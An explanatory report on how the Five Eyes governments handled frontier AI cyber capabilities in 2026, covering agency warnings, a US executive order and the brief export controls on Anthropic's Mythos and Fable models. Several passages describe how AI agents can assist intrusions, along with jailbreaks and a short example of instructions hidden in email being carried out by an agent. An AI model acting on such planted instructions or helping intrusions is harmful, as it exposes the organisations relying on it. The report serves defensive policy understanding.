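# How the Five Eyes alliance treats frontier AI capabilities as a national security matter

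## The Five Eyes, frontier models and what is at issue

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, five countries that share intelligence more closely than any other group of states. In 2026 their governments began to work together on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as a matter of national security. Their main concern is hacking, because a model that reads and writes software well can also find the flaws that intruders exploit.

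On 22 June 2026 the heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that frontier AI models would transform both attack and defence within months. Ten days earlier the United States had told Anthropic, the American company that makes the Mythos and Fable models, to keep the two strongest of them from every foreign national, including Britons, Canadians, Australians and New Zealanders. Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers to be sure of complying. The five governments agree, then, that the capability is dangerous, but they have no public agreement on how much of it is too much or on who may use it.

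### An alliance for sharing intelligence

The alliance grew out of wartime code-breaking. In February 1941, ten months before the United States entered the war, American code-breakers visited Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre. The BBC's *Diary reveals birth of secret UK-US spy pact* traces the partnership to those meetings, which the centre's head, Alastair Denniston, noted in his diary. The US Army and US Navy then each developed their own relationships with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to the *UKUSA Agreement Release* from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications. President Truman continued the arrangement after the war. *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* (Kim and Perlin, 2019) describes a September 1945 memorandum in which he left it to the secretaries of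 war and the navy to extend, modify or end the collaboration.

Britain and the United States signed a formal agreement in March 1946 on signals intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from intercepted communications. It was first called BRUSA and later became known as the UKUSA Agreement. The NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) dates Canada's entry to 1948 and that of Australia and New Zealand to 1956. The text became public in 2010.

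Under the 1955 version, the partners share all their signals intelligence by default, along with the methods they use to gather it. An appendix commits them to pass on both raw intercepts and finished reports "continuously, currently and without request". A 1997 NSA paper for President Clinton, quoted by Kim and Perlin, describes the exchange as unrestricted except where a party excludes something, and gives "U.S. ONLY" information as its example. A commercial AI model is not signals intelligence, so this default does not oblige Washington to share one. The default might, however, cover a technique for breaking into networks that the NSA developed with a model's help, because the agreement includes methods.

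Nobody outside the agencies can look up how they would settle such a case. The main text has barely changed since 1946. The partners have instead adapted the arrangement through appendices, memoranda and working habits, some of which they never wrote down. In 1993 NSA staff conceded that no single document described the exchange with Britain in enough detail, and that a list of everything the two sides shared would take too long to compile.

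The alliance has no power to make law. It has no parliament, court or regulator, and each agency answers to its own government. The GCSB's *About us* states that New Zealand's signals agency cooperates with its partners subject to New Zealand's laws and those of the country sharing with it. The NZSIS's *Cooperating with overseas public authorities*, the New Zealand policy on such cooperation, adds that members act in the interests of their own governments and expect to be able to disagree without harming the wider relationship. Members have disagreed about what the alliance is for. Scoop's *Mixed Sight* recounts that in 2021 New Zealand's foreign minister, Nanaia Mahuta, objected to "expanding the remit" of the Five Eyes and to using it as the first channel for public messages on a range of issues. A common rule for AI models would therefore require five national decisions, and any government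 could decline.

### Three groups under one name

Three separate groups are involved in the five countries' joint work on AI, but news reports tend to credit "the Five Eyes" with anything the countries' officials do together.

| Country | Signals intelligence agency | Cyber agency whose head signed the June statement | Minister at the Sydney meeting in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Tony Burke |
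| Canada | Communications Security Establishment | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Gary Anandasangaree |
| New Zealand | Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) | National Cyber Security Centre | Mark Mitchell |
| United Kingdom | Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) | National Cyber Security Centre | Shabana Mahmood |
| United States | National Security Agency (NSA) | NSA's Cyber Security Directorate; Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Markwayne Mullin |

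The signals intelligence agencies intercept and analyse foreign communications, and the UKUSA Agreement is between them. The cyber agencies help governments and companies defend their networks. Five of the six cyber agencies belong to a signals agency, and the sixth, CISA, is part of the US Department of Homeland Security. The ministers responsible for borders, policing and domestic security meet once a year as the Five Country Ministerial, where they discuss AI along with terrorism, drugs and online scams.

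The Five Eyes labels are easily confused. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) credited the June statement to the intelligence alliance, which is half right given where most of the signatories work. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) wrongly credited it to the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, a forum of the agencies' watchdogs. Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, described the Sydney meeting to reporters as one of "Five Eyes countries".

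The groups have different powers, so it matters which one is acting. The cyber agencies mostly advise, although CISA can issue binding directives to civilian US government departments. The ministers can take proposals to their own cabinets. The US Commerce Department, which cut off access to the two models in June, belongs to none of the three groups.

An agency may also want a software flaw fixed at home while having a use for it abroad. The GCSB says its mission is to provide both "intelligence advantage and cyber resilience", and a model that is good at finding software flaws helps with either. New Zealand's rules treat the two kinds of work differently. According to the NZSIS document, the country's agencies need a minister's authorisation to give intelligence to a foreign partner, but not to give protective security help. They can therefore share advice on defending against AI-enabled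 attacks more easily than a secret report on who is preparing one.

### What a frontier model is

An AI model of this sort is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, its parameters. Developers set these by training the model on enormous amounts of text and computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as better ones appear. The June statement does not define the term. Inside Privacy's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies Issue Statement Regarding AI-Related Shifts in Cybersecurity Risks* interprets it as the latest generation of models able to identify and exploit security vulnerabilities. The agencies fear this skill, but developers do not build frontier models mainly for hacking. Much of the skill comes with general competence at programming, so it is hard to remove without damaging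 the product.

What a government can do about a model depends on how people access it. Most frontier models run on their developer's own computers, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can close accounts and apply safeguards, which are training, filters and account checks meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. A way round these safeguards is called a jailbreak. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run them privately, and nobody can recall the copies.

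### How an intrusion proceeds

Suppose a hospital runs a server to which clinics upload scans. The server's software fails to check the length of file names, and an overlong name spills into a part of memory that holds instructions. This flaw is a vulnerability, meaning that it lets someone do what the software's owner did not intend. An attacker who finds it still has to build an exploit, in this case a file whose name carries commands that the server will run. Sending the file gets the attacker into one machine, which seldom holds what they want. The attacker then searches it for stored passwords, logs in to neighbouring machines and works towards the patient records or the backups. Many intruders don't need to find or exploit a software vulnerability because they start with a stolen password or trick an employee.

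Defenders remove the flaw by installing a patch, which is an update to the software. Until the software's maker learns of the vulnerability and fixes it, the vulnerability is a zero-day and no patch exists. Once published, a patch protects only those who install it. It also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. The hospital has to test the update and take the server out of service to install it, and until it has done so it is exposed to a flaw that everyone can now study.

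A model can help with nearly all of these steps. It can search code for suspicious passages, with many copies working at once. It can draft an exploit, run it, study the error and try again. It can write the message that deceives the employee. An agent, which is a model that an operator has given tools and left to work unattended, can issue commands inside a network, read the results and choose the next machine. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) treats finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as the central concern, because models do both at unprecedented speed and scale.

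Defenders can use the same skills to find the flaw first, draft the patch and watch the network for odd behaviour. A model helps least with installing the patch at the hospital, because someone still has to take the server offline. This is why the Five Eyes cyber security agencies single out operational systems with long update cycles.

It is harder to say how far the pace has already changed. At the Sydney meeting, Burke (2026, *Press Conference*) said the time from finding a vulnerability to exploiting it had fallen from two and a half years to about 10 hours. He gave no source, and any such average depends heavily on which vulnerabilities one counts, so his figures are better evidence of what ministers believe than of the true interval.

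### What it means to "classify" a capability

In this debate, "classify" can mean three things. A government may call a capability a security concern, which requires only a public statement. It may place a capability above a formal threshold, which requires a test, a cut-off and some consequence for models above the cut-off. Or it may make information about the capability secret, with or without a threshold.

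Publicly, the alliance has only named the capabilities that concern it, and only in general terms. In June the six agency heads identified no model and no level of skill. In August the ministers "discussed" the characteristics of a model that may call for more government scrutiny, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), but their communiqué lists none of them. Britain and Canada went a little further in October. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits them to share information on frontier AI risks and to explore coordinated evaluations. Testing models in the same way would make it easier for governments to agree on a threshold later, but would not itself set one.

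Only the United States has publicly set up a threshold process, and the process is secret. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Developers may offer such a model to the government for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, the organisations approved for early access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define the category. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers as they see fit, but customers and allied parliaments have no right to see how officials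 reached those assessments.

American officials had until 1 August to set the threshold, but they did not need it to act. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a named export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented.

The allies may have gone further in private. Burke told reporters that he would always be limited in what he could say about security talks. The five governments routinely share secrets and could have agreed on a threshold without disclosing it, but the public record contains no sign of one.

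### The main events of 2026

- **April:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview; it describes its Mythos models' ability to find software vulnerabilities as unprecedented, according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026).
- **2 June:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.
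- **22 June:** The heads of the six cyber agencies publish their joint statement.
- **26 June to 1 July:** Commerce exempts a list of named organisations, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), then withdraws the controls on 30 June, and access returns the next day.
- **25 to 26 August:** The five countries' home affairs, interior and security ministers meet in Sydney.

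## Why the cyber agencies say to strengthen defences now

In their June statement, the heads of the six cyber agencies told company boards and executives that AI is making break-ins faster and easier, and that organisations should repair their ordinary security before the next models arrive. The three-page statement contains almost no evidence for this. Most of the evidence is in assessments and guidance that the agencies issued separately between January 2024 and August 2026, which make the case considerably stronger.

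### The statement of 22 June 2026

Stephanie Crowe signed for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand and Richard Horne for the United Kingdom. Nick Andersen of CISA and David Imbordino of the NSA signed for the United States.

The Five Eyes agency heads expect frontier models to "exceed current industry expectations" and to transform both attack and defence, and they add, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They do not say whose expectations they mean or what a model would have to do to exceed them, so whether the forecast has come true depends on measurements they did not specify.

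The agency heads also say that AI now lets people attempt attacks that used to require more skill, and that it shortens the time between someone discovering a vulnerability and someone exploiting it. They believe that adversaries already use AI to work faster.

They then recommend five actions. For the hospital with the flawed scan server, these would work as follows:

1. Reduce the attack surface, which is everything an outsider can reach. The hospital asks whether the scan server needs an internet connection at all, and isolates it if not.
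2. Patch faster, especially on operational systems with long update cycles.
3. Deal with legacy systems, meaning old equipment whose makers no longer issue patches.
4. Tighten control over who can log in to what, so that a password stolen from the scan server does not also open the patient records.
5. Prepare for incidents by testing response plans, on the assumption that somebody will eventually get in.

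Only the second action requires a patch. The others limit the damage from zero-days and from machines that nobody can update. "We can't patch everything," Paul Chichester of the British agency said in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, urging organisations to design their networks with that in mind. The agency heads also want software makers to build products securely and ship them with safe settings, which would spare customers some of this work.

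None of this advice is new, as the agency heads themselves admit. Their argument is that AI has raised the price of ignoring it.

### Two uses of "months"

In their forecast, the agency heads use "months" for the time until the capabilities arrive. Near the end, they use it for how long a risk assessment stays valid, writing that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years".

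A company can act on the warning about assumptions without believing the forecast. Suppose a board reviews cyber risk every January and assumes that attackers need a week to turn a published patch into an exploit. If attackers can do it in a day by March, the board will rely on a wrong number for ten months, even if no better AI model appears in that time.

*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in May 2025, judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely over that period and expected skilled people to stay involved. Less than a year later, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Claude Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in some of its runs. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not refute the forecast. But a company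 that had put off strengthening its defences because of the forecast would have had little time left to prepare.

### What the agencies left out, and what reporters added

The agency heads ask software vendors and the rest of industry to "act now and work together". They do not ask developers to delay, test or restrict anything, and they do not mention the American restrictions on Mythos and Fable. They name no model or hostile state and give no threshold or figure.

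The cyber agencies also never call AI a national security threat. They call cyber risk "a core business risk". In April, Sky News' *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* reported that Horne did not consider AI a national security threat at that point, because the new models were exposing more vulnerabilities rather than inventing new kinds of attack. He still wanted organisations to act with ten times the urgency. The agencies' case for better defences therefore does not depend on treating the models themselves as a security threat, although other parts of the five governments do treat them that way.

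The agencies plausibly left out these details because they advise the owners of networks and do not license AI models, and because advice tied to one product would date quickly. Without them, though, a finance director cannot tell from the statement whether to spend 5% more on security or to double the budget. Raphael Satter of Reuters called the statement "light on details" and noted that it mostly repeated standard advice.

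Much of the other coverage was more dramatic than what the agency heads wrote. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* (Regan, 2026) described attacks that could overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses. *AI cyber threat is 'months, not years' away, Western intelligence agencies warn* (Davies, 2026) described models "wreaking havoc" on governments and businesses, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described models "crippling" them. The agency heads wrote that breaches will occur and that preparation can stop them from becoming major crises. They did not predict that any government would be overwhelmed.

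Some reporters also changed what would arrive within months. *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the months as the time until dangerous models are publicly released. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* went further, reporting that the agencies expected such capabilities to become broadly available within the year despite the AI companies' efforts to restrict them. That would be a forecast that access controls will fail, which the agency heads did not make. They did not say whether they meant capabilities that exist inside a developer's laboratory, are available to a few approved customers, or are available to anyone. The Straits Times merged the two uses of "months" into a single claim that models would outsmart current security know-how within that time.

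Other reports named specific countries. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) linked the advice to fears about China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the US House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop that the warning underscored how close China was to matching American models. Unnamed officials told Axios that the rapid progress of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency. The officials' remarks are separate evidence from a signed text, and weaker, though they may well describe what the agencies think in private. Nobody can ask an unnamed official for the basis of the claim.

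The Record's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm about AI’s threat to cybersecurity* kept closest to the wording and is the safest of these summaries.

### How the agencies reached this view

The agencies' early joint work was mainly about protecting AI systems from attackers. In November 2023 the NCSC published guidelines on developing AI securely, as part of its work with partners abroad. In January 2024 it turned to what attackers might do with AI, in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*.

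At that time its analysts thought AI would mostly help with deception. They expected it to help novices a great deal with phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files), but expected little or no help for anyone in moving from one machine to another inside a network. The phrase "AI lowers the barrier" already appears in this assessment, where it refers to unskilled criminals getting into accounts and gathering information. The analysts also observed that attackers were exploiting newly patched flaws sooner than before, so that trend began before the models that now worry the agencies.

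By May 2025 the NCSC had changed its emphasis, and its analysts thought the most significant development would very probably be AI that helps people find vulnerabilities and build exploits. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and they were almost certain that AI would shorten it further. They also predicted a divide between organisations that kept up and a large number that did not, because they saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027. The June statement's claims about the present were therefore more than a year old. The agency heads added the joint signature and the short timeline.

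Two days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice that contains the core of the agencies' reasoning. Software has always had flaws, but finding the serious ones took rare expertise and a lot of time, so many stayed hidden for years. A model that can search code with little effort removes the protection that the scarcity of skilled people gave to flawed software, even without creating any new flaws.

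In one release, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos had found, according to further advice that the Australian Signals Directorate issued on 30 April. The flaws were all of familiar types, but the model found them much faster, and in this case defenders found them before attackers did.

In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a rush of software updates as AI exposes decades of neglected code. He limited the claim to AI used by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". The June statement has no such limit, but the testing available that spring better supports Whitehouse's version, because Claude Mythos often got stuck in the British institute's more complex simulated networks and needed further human guidance.

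The Australian directorate also concluded that it was no longer safe to assume attackers would lag many months behind, because researchers had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos' techniques for finding vulnerabilities. In the British tests, Mythos kept improving as testers gave it more computing power, with no plateau, so attackers could make up for some missing skill by spending more money.

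The agencies argue for acting early because attackers can adopt better AI models faster than organisations can strengthen their defences. An attacker benefits from a better model on the day they get access to it. A hospital may need months to divide its network into sections and years to replace a scanner that runs on obsolete software. If it waits for proof that attackers have the new capability, they will already be able to use it while the hospital makes these changes.

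There was also evidence that slower defensive work, such as dividing a network, helps. Claude Mythos frequently failed to progress where the testers had done this, particularly at the boundary between office computers and the systems that control machinery. The Australians took this to mean that existing controls, properly installed, still hinder AI-enabled attacks. The finding concerned one model in April, and by the agencies' own reasoning such findings can go out of date within months.

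Taking the advice benefits an organisation even if the forecast is wrong, because the same measures stop human intruders, who were already active. In The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), Horne attributed most of those incidents to hostile governments. The rate had held fairly steady since the previous October, so it is a reason to have good defences at any time, but it does not show that an AI-driven surge had begun.

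This argument gives organisations a reason to do more, but doesn't establish how much more. Better security takes money and staff, and every update carries some risk of breaking what it is meant to protect. The Australian Signals Directorate and the Australian Institute of Company Directors gave boards some help on 5 August by publishing a ranked list of priorities. They put reducing the attack surface and fixing software vulnerabilities first, followed by replacing legacy systems, tightening access and preparing for incidents. They also wrote that frontier models "are currently" transforming attack and defence, whereas the June forecast had used the future tense.

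### What faster patching achieves

To illustrate the case for faster patching with made-up but reasonable numbers, suppose a hospital group has 100 servers that need the same patch, and its staff halve the number of unpatched servers every 30 days. Fifty remain unpatched after 30 days, 25 after 60 and about 12 after 90. The unpatched share on day *t* is 2^(−t/30).

A server is exposed on any day when a working exploit exists and the server still lacks the patch. If the exploit appears on day *t*, the average exposure is the sum of the unpatched shares on all the days that follow, which comes to:

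(30 / ln 2) × 2^(−t/30) days per server

Since ln 2 is about 0.693, the first part is about 43 days. If an exploit appears on day 20, 63 of the 100 servers are still unpatched, and the average exposure is 27 days. If AI helps an attacker build the exploit by day 2, 95 are unpatched and the average rises to 41 days. The table shows the same calculation for faster patching, replacing 30 with the shorter halving time.

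| Time to halve the unpatched share | Exploit on day 20 | Exploit on day 2 | Exploit on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 27 days | 41 days | 43 days |
| 15 days | 9 days | 20 days | 22 days |
| 3 days | about 1 hour | 2.7 days | 4.3 days |

To offset the attacker being ready on day 2 instead of day 20, the hospital group would have to cut its halving time from 30 days to about 20. Cutting it to 15 would leave the group better off than before, with an average exposure of 20 days.

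For an organisation that patches slowly, most of the harm comes before exploits become very fast. If an exploit arrives on day 2 instead of day 20, exposure rises by 14 days, but if it arrives on the day of release instead of day 2, exposure rises by only two more. The August guidance warns that AI could cut the time needed to find and exploit vulnerabilities from days to hours, which matters most to organisations that already patch quickly. With a halving time of 3 days, an exploit on day 0 instead of day 2 raises average exposure by more than half.

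American and Australian officials have already asked for patching speeds near the bottom of the table. CISA told US government departments in June to fix some serious vulnerabilities within three days. The Australians recommended in April that organisations "adopt a patch every day mentality" and spend less time testing patches. They also recommended that organisations consider patching even minor flaws, because attackers can chain several together. Horne told Sky News that the time for applying critical patches was falling from days to minutes.

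The calculation covers one flaw, but a patch wave would bring many. If the number of exploited flaws doubles, the hospital group would have to halve its patching time to 15 days to keep its total exposure roughly the same. A wave could also overload the staff and slow their patching.

The formula also assumes that somebody eventually patches every server. Suppose instead that 5 of the 100 run software nobody can update. Over a year, with an exploit available on day 2, those five raise the average exposure from 41 days to about 57. Halving the patching time reduces it only to 37 days, half of which comes from those five servers. This is the best argument for replacing or isolating legacy systems as well as patching faster.

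Zero-days leave servers more exposed than any case in the table. If attackers have an exploit 30 days before the patch comes out, every server is exposed for those 30 days and then for another 43 on average. The June statement's window includes such cases because it runs from discovery to exploitation, while the table starts on the day the patch comes out.

In other ways the numbers overstate the danger. Sensible staff patch internet-facing servers first, and attackers may never target an exposed server. Dividing the network and monitoring it may also stop an intruder who gets in. NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's cyber agency, relies on those further defences, on the reasoning that organisations will have less time to patch and should therefore assume that someone will break in.

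### Using AI in defence

The agency heads also tell defenders to use AI, since their adversaries already do. They recommend using it to find vulnerabilities earlier, improve software, watch for unusual behaviour and respond faster to incidents.

Organisations may not need the strongest models to strengthen their defences. In a mid-2026 update, the Australian Signals Directorate found that mid-tier models with a good harness can match a top model. A harness is the software around a model that plans its tasks, gives it tools and checks its results. Microsoft's MDASH, for example, coordinates more than 100 specialised agents to find flaws and prove that they are exploitable. Australia's home affairs department likewise told government bodies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier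 AI*. But attackers can use harnesses too.

Finding flaws also creates work for customers, who have to install the patches. Microsoft's June 2026 release contained 206 patches, its largest number on record. Horne thinks the long-term effect could be positive if suppliers use AI to find flaws in their own products, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. Until then, an organisation that scans its code with AI gains little if it cannot fix the flaws it finds.

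AI tools can themselves give intruders a way in. On 1 May 2026, seven weeks before the June statement, the same six agencies published joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026). They advised organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency (quoted in TinyFish, *Five Eyes to Enterprises*). If the hospital let an agent read incoming email and change server settings, an attacker could hide instructions in a message and have the agent carry them out.

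New Zealand's June guidance advises organisations that search their code with AI to do so preferably in a test environment, to give the tool only the permissions it needs and to check whether the vendor will end up with their source code. The Australian list for boards is also cautious, making the use of AI for defence a medium-term priority behind the patching, access controls and incident planning that organisations should already have in place.

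## Why the United States restricts access to the strongest models

The cyber agencies ask network owners to prepare for frontier models but do not restrict the models themselves. The US government has gone further and begun to influence who may use the strongest models, and when. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show such models to the government before releasing them. Developers can decline, at least on paper. Ten days later the Commerce Department issued a binding order under export law that barred foreigners from using two models Anthropic was already supplying to customers.

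### The case for choosing the users

A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software gives its users an advantage over everyone who lacks it. The advantage lasts only until others catch up, so it matters who gets the model first. A government that sees the model as a strategic asset will want software makers, banks and power companies to get it first and hostile intelligence services to get it last.

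Early access gives defenders time to find and fix flaws. The hospital group in the previous section has a halving time of 30 days. If attackers must wait two weeks for the model that lets them build an exploit, the average exposure per server from one flaw falls from 43 days to 31. A strong model may find hundreds of flaws. The reduction disappears, though, if attackers can find the same flaws by other means.

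The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, defends the executive order as a standard version of schemes like OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which already gave vetted defenders the company's models before the public got them. The institute sees an added benefit in the government learning early what new models can do.

A hostile intelligence service could open an account through a front company and look like any other customer, which is a reason to limit access to a short list of approved users rather than ban specific ones. A rival with access can also copy part of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes Anthropic's frequent warnings that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this to its models.

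A released model can also be hard to recall. Holding back a harmless model deprives its developer of a few weeks of sales and defenders of a few weeks of use, but officials may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous one. Open-weight models are the clearest case, as Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). A model that runs on its developer's own computers is easier to withdraw, and Anthropic switched its two off on the day the order arrived. But withdrawing a model doesn't take back the flaws that customers have already found or the answers that a rival has already collected.

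Good safeguards would weaken this case, because a model that reliably refused to help intruders could safely be released to anyone. But in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It also thinks someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of a model's hacking skills. If so, controlling who has an account is an important second barrier.

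This supports giving defenders access before everyone else, but it is not a reason to limit that early access to Americans. A bank in Toronto runs much the same software as a bank in Chicago, and an American criminal is as dangerous to both as a foreign one. Nationality is therefore at best a rough guide to what the government wants to know about a user.

### What the executive order sets up

Trump gave officials 60 days to build the system, with the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in the lead. According to the text in the Federal Register, it has five steps:

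1. **Testing.** The agencies develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process, a set of standard tests of how well models can hack.
2. **Setting the threshold.** The director of the NSA determines the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but none of them has a veto.
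3. **Asking.** A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
4. **Government access.** The developer can give the government a qualifying model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
5. **Choosing partners.** The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will have early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

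General release comes after these steps, on a date the order does not regulate. The 30 days are therefore the government's head start. Banks and utilities get their head start only after the fifth step, and Trump set no minimum or maximum length for it, so a developer could give its partners two months or two days.

The order also calls for requirements on how the government may use a model during its 30 days, but it does not set any. It leaves open whether the NSA may use that time to look for flaws to exploit abroad rather than report.

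Under Trump's order, CISA is to make it easier, where appropriate, for some defenders to use covered models, namely government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order does not mention allies, and its stated purpose includes an "America First cybersecurity effort" and "global AI dominance". But it does not restrict trusted partners to Americans, so officials could approve a British or Australian agency without amending it.

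Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets the clause as a rejection of "an FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines. But it points out that section 3 still creates a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which is what a compulsory system would need most.

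The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, so it left the Commerce Department's powers under export law untouched. Under section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer that felt forced to hand over a model could not sue based on the promise that the scheme was voluntary.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had two versions of its strongest model. Mythos 5 was the more capable, and Fable 5, the version for the general public, had reduced abilities in areas including hacking and biology. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model, re-exporting it, transferring it within a foreign country, or giving any foreign person access.

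Export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, along with any organisation incorporated abroad. The order therefore applied to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa just as it did to an intelligence officer in Moscow, but not to a Canadian with permanent residence. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, according to The Next Web (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models available.

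The order reportedly came after a US company warned senior officials that researchers had found a jailbreak. Anthropic disputed the jailbreak's significance. In its statement that day, it objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer could release anything new if the government applied the same standard to every company.

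Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the finding down because it was defending its main product. But it also wrote that the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, which would be hard to invent because either could deny it. If that is right, officials had already had a chance to examine the model, and the dispute was about what happened after someone reported a problem.

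The government's account so far is consistent with this. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that Commerce had sent the letter. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to issues with the release and mentioned continuing talks about fixing the vulnerabilities. Neither official published evidence of what the model had done. Outsiders can't judge whether the shutdown was proportionate from an interested party's detailed account and an anonymous official's short accusation.

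On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

The stronger model came back first, which makes more sense if the government wanted to choose the users than if it simply feared the model's abilities. Operators of critical infrastructure could use the model while the general public, among whom a jailbreak would do the most damage, waited. The exemption for foreign employees also suggests that nationality was not the real worry, since officials accepted foreign staff once they trusted the employer.

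On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, this time to Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, and withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts the length of the standoff at 18 days. Commerce acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear which technical or policy changes had satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreign nationals. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, so the settlement cannot have depended on keeping foreigners out.

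Lutnick wrote on X that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order, but the text of its section on frontier models gave officials no authority to require such approval.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds in the letter of 12 June. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service. That rule concerns particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

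The public record supports the government's fear that hostile intelligence services would use such models, according to Mayer Brown, but there is no precedent for using the military intelligence rule to justify the order's licence requirement for every foreign person in the world. The letter also did not identify which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

Both grounds also apply only if something has been exported. When a customer in London sends Fable a question, the model runs on its developer's computers and the customer receives only the answer. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, which were still on the department's website in June. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which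 would let Commerce regulate such access. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that the department lacks the power today. The bill is some evidence of that but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write an agency's existing powers into law.

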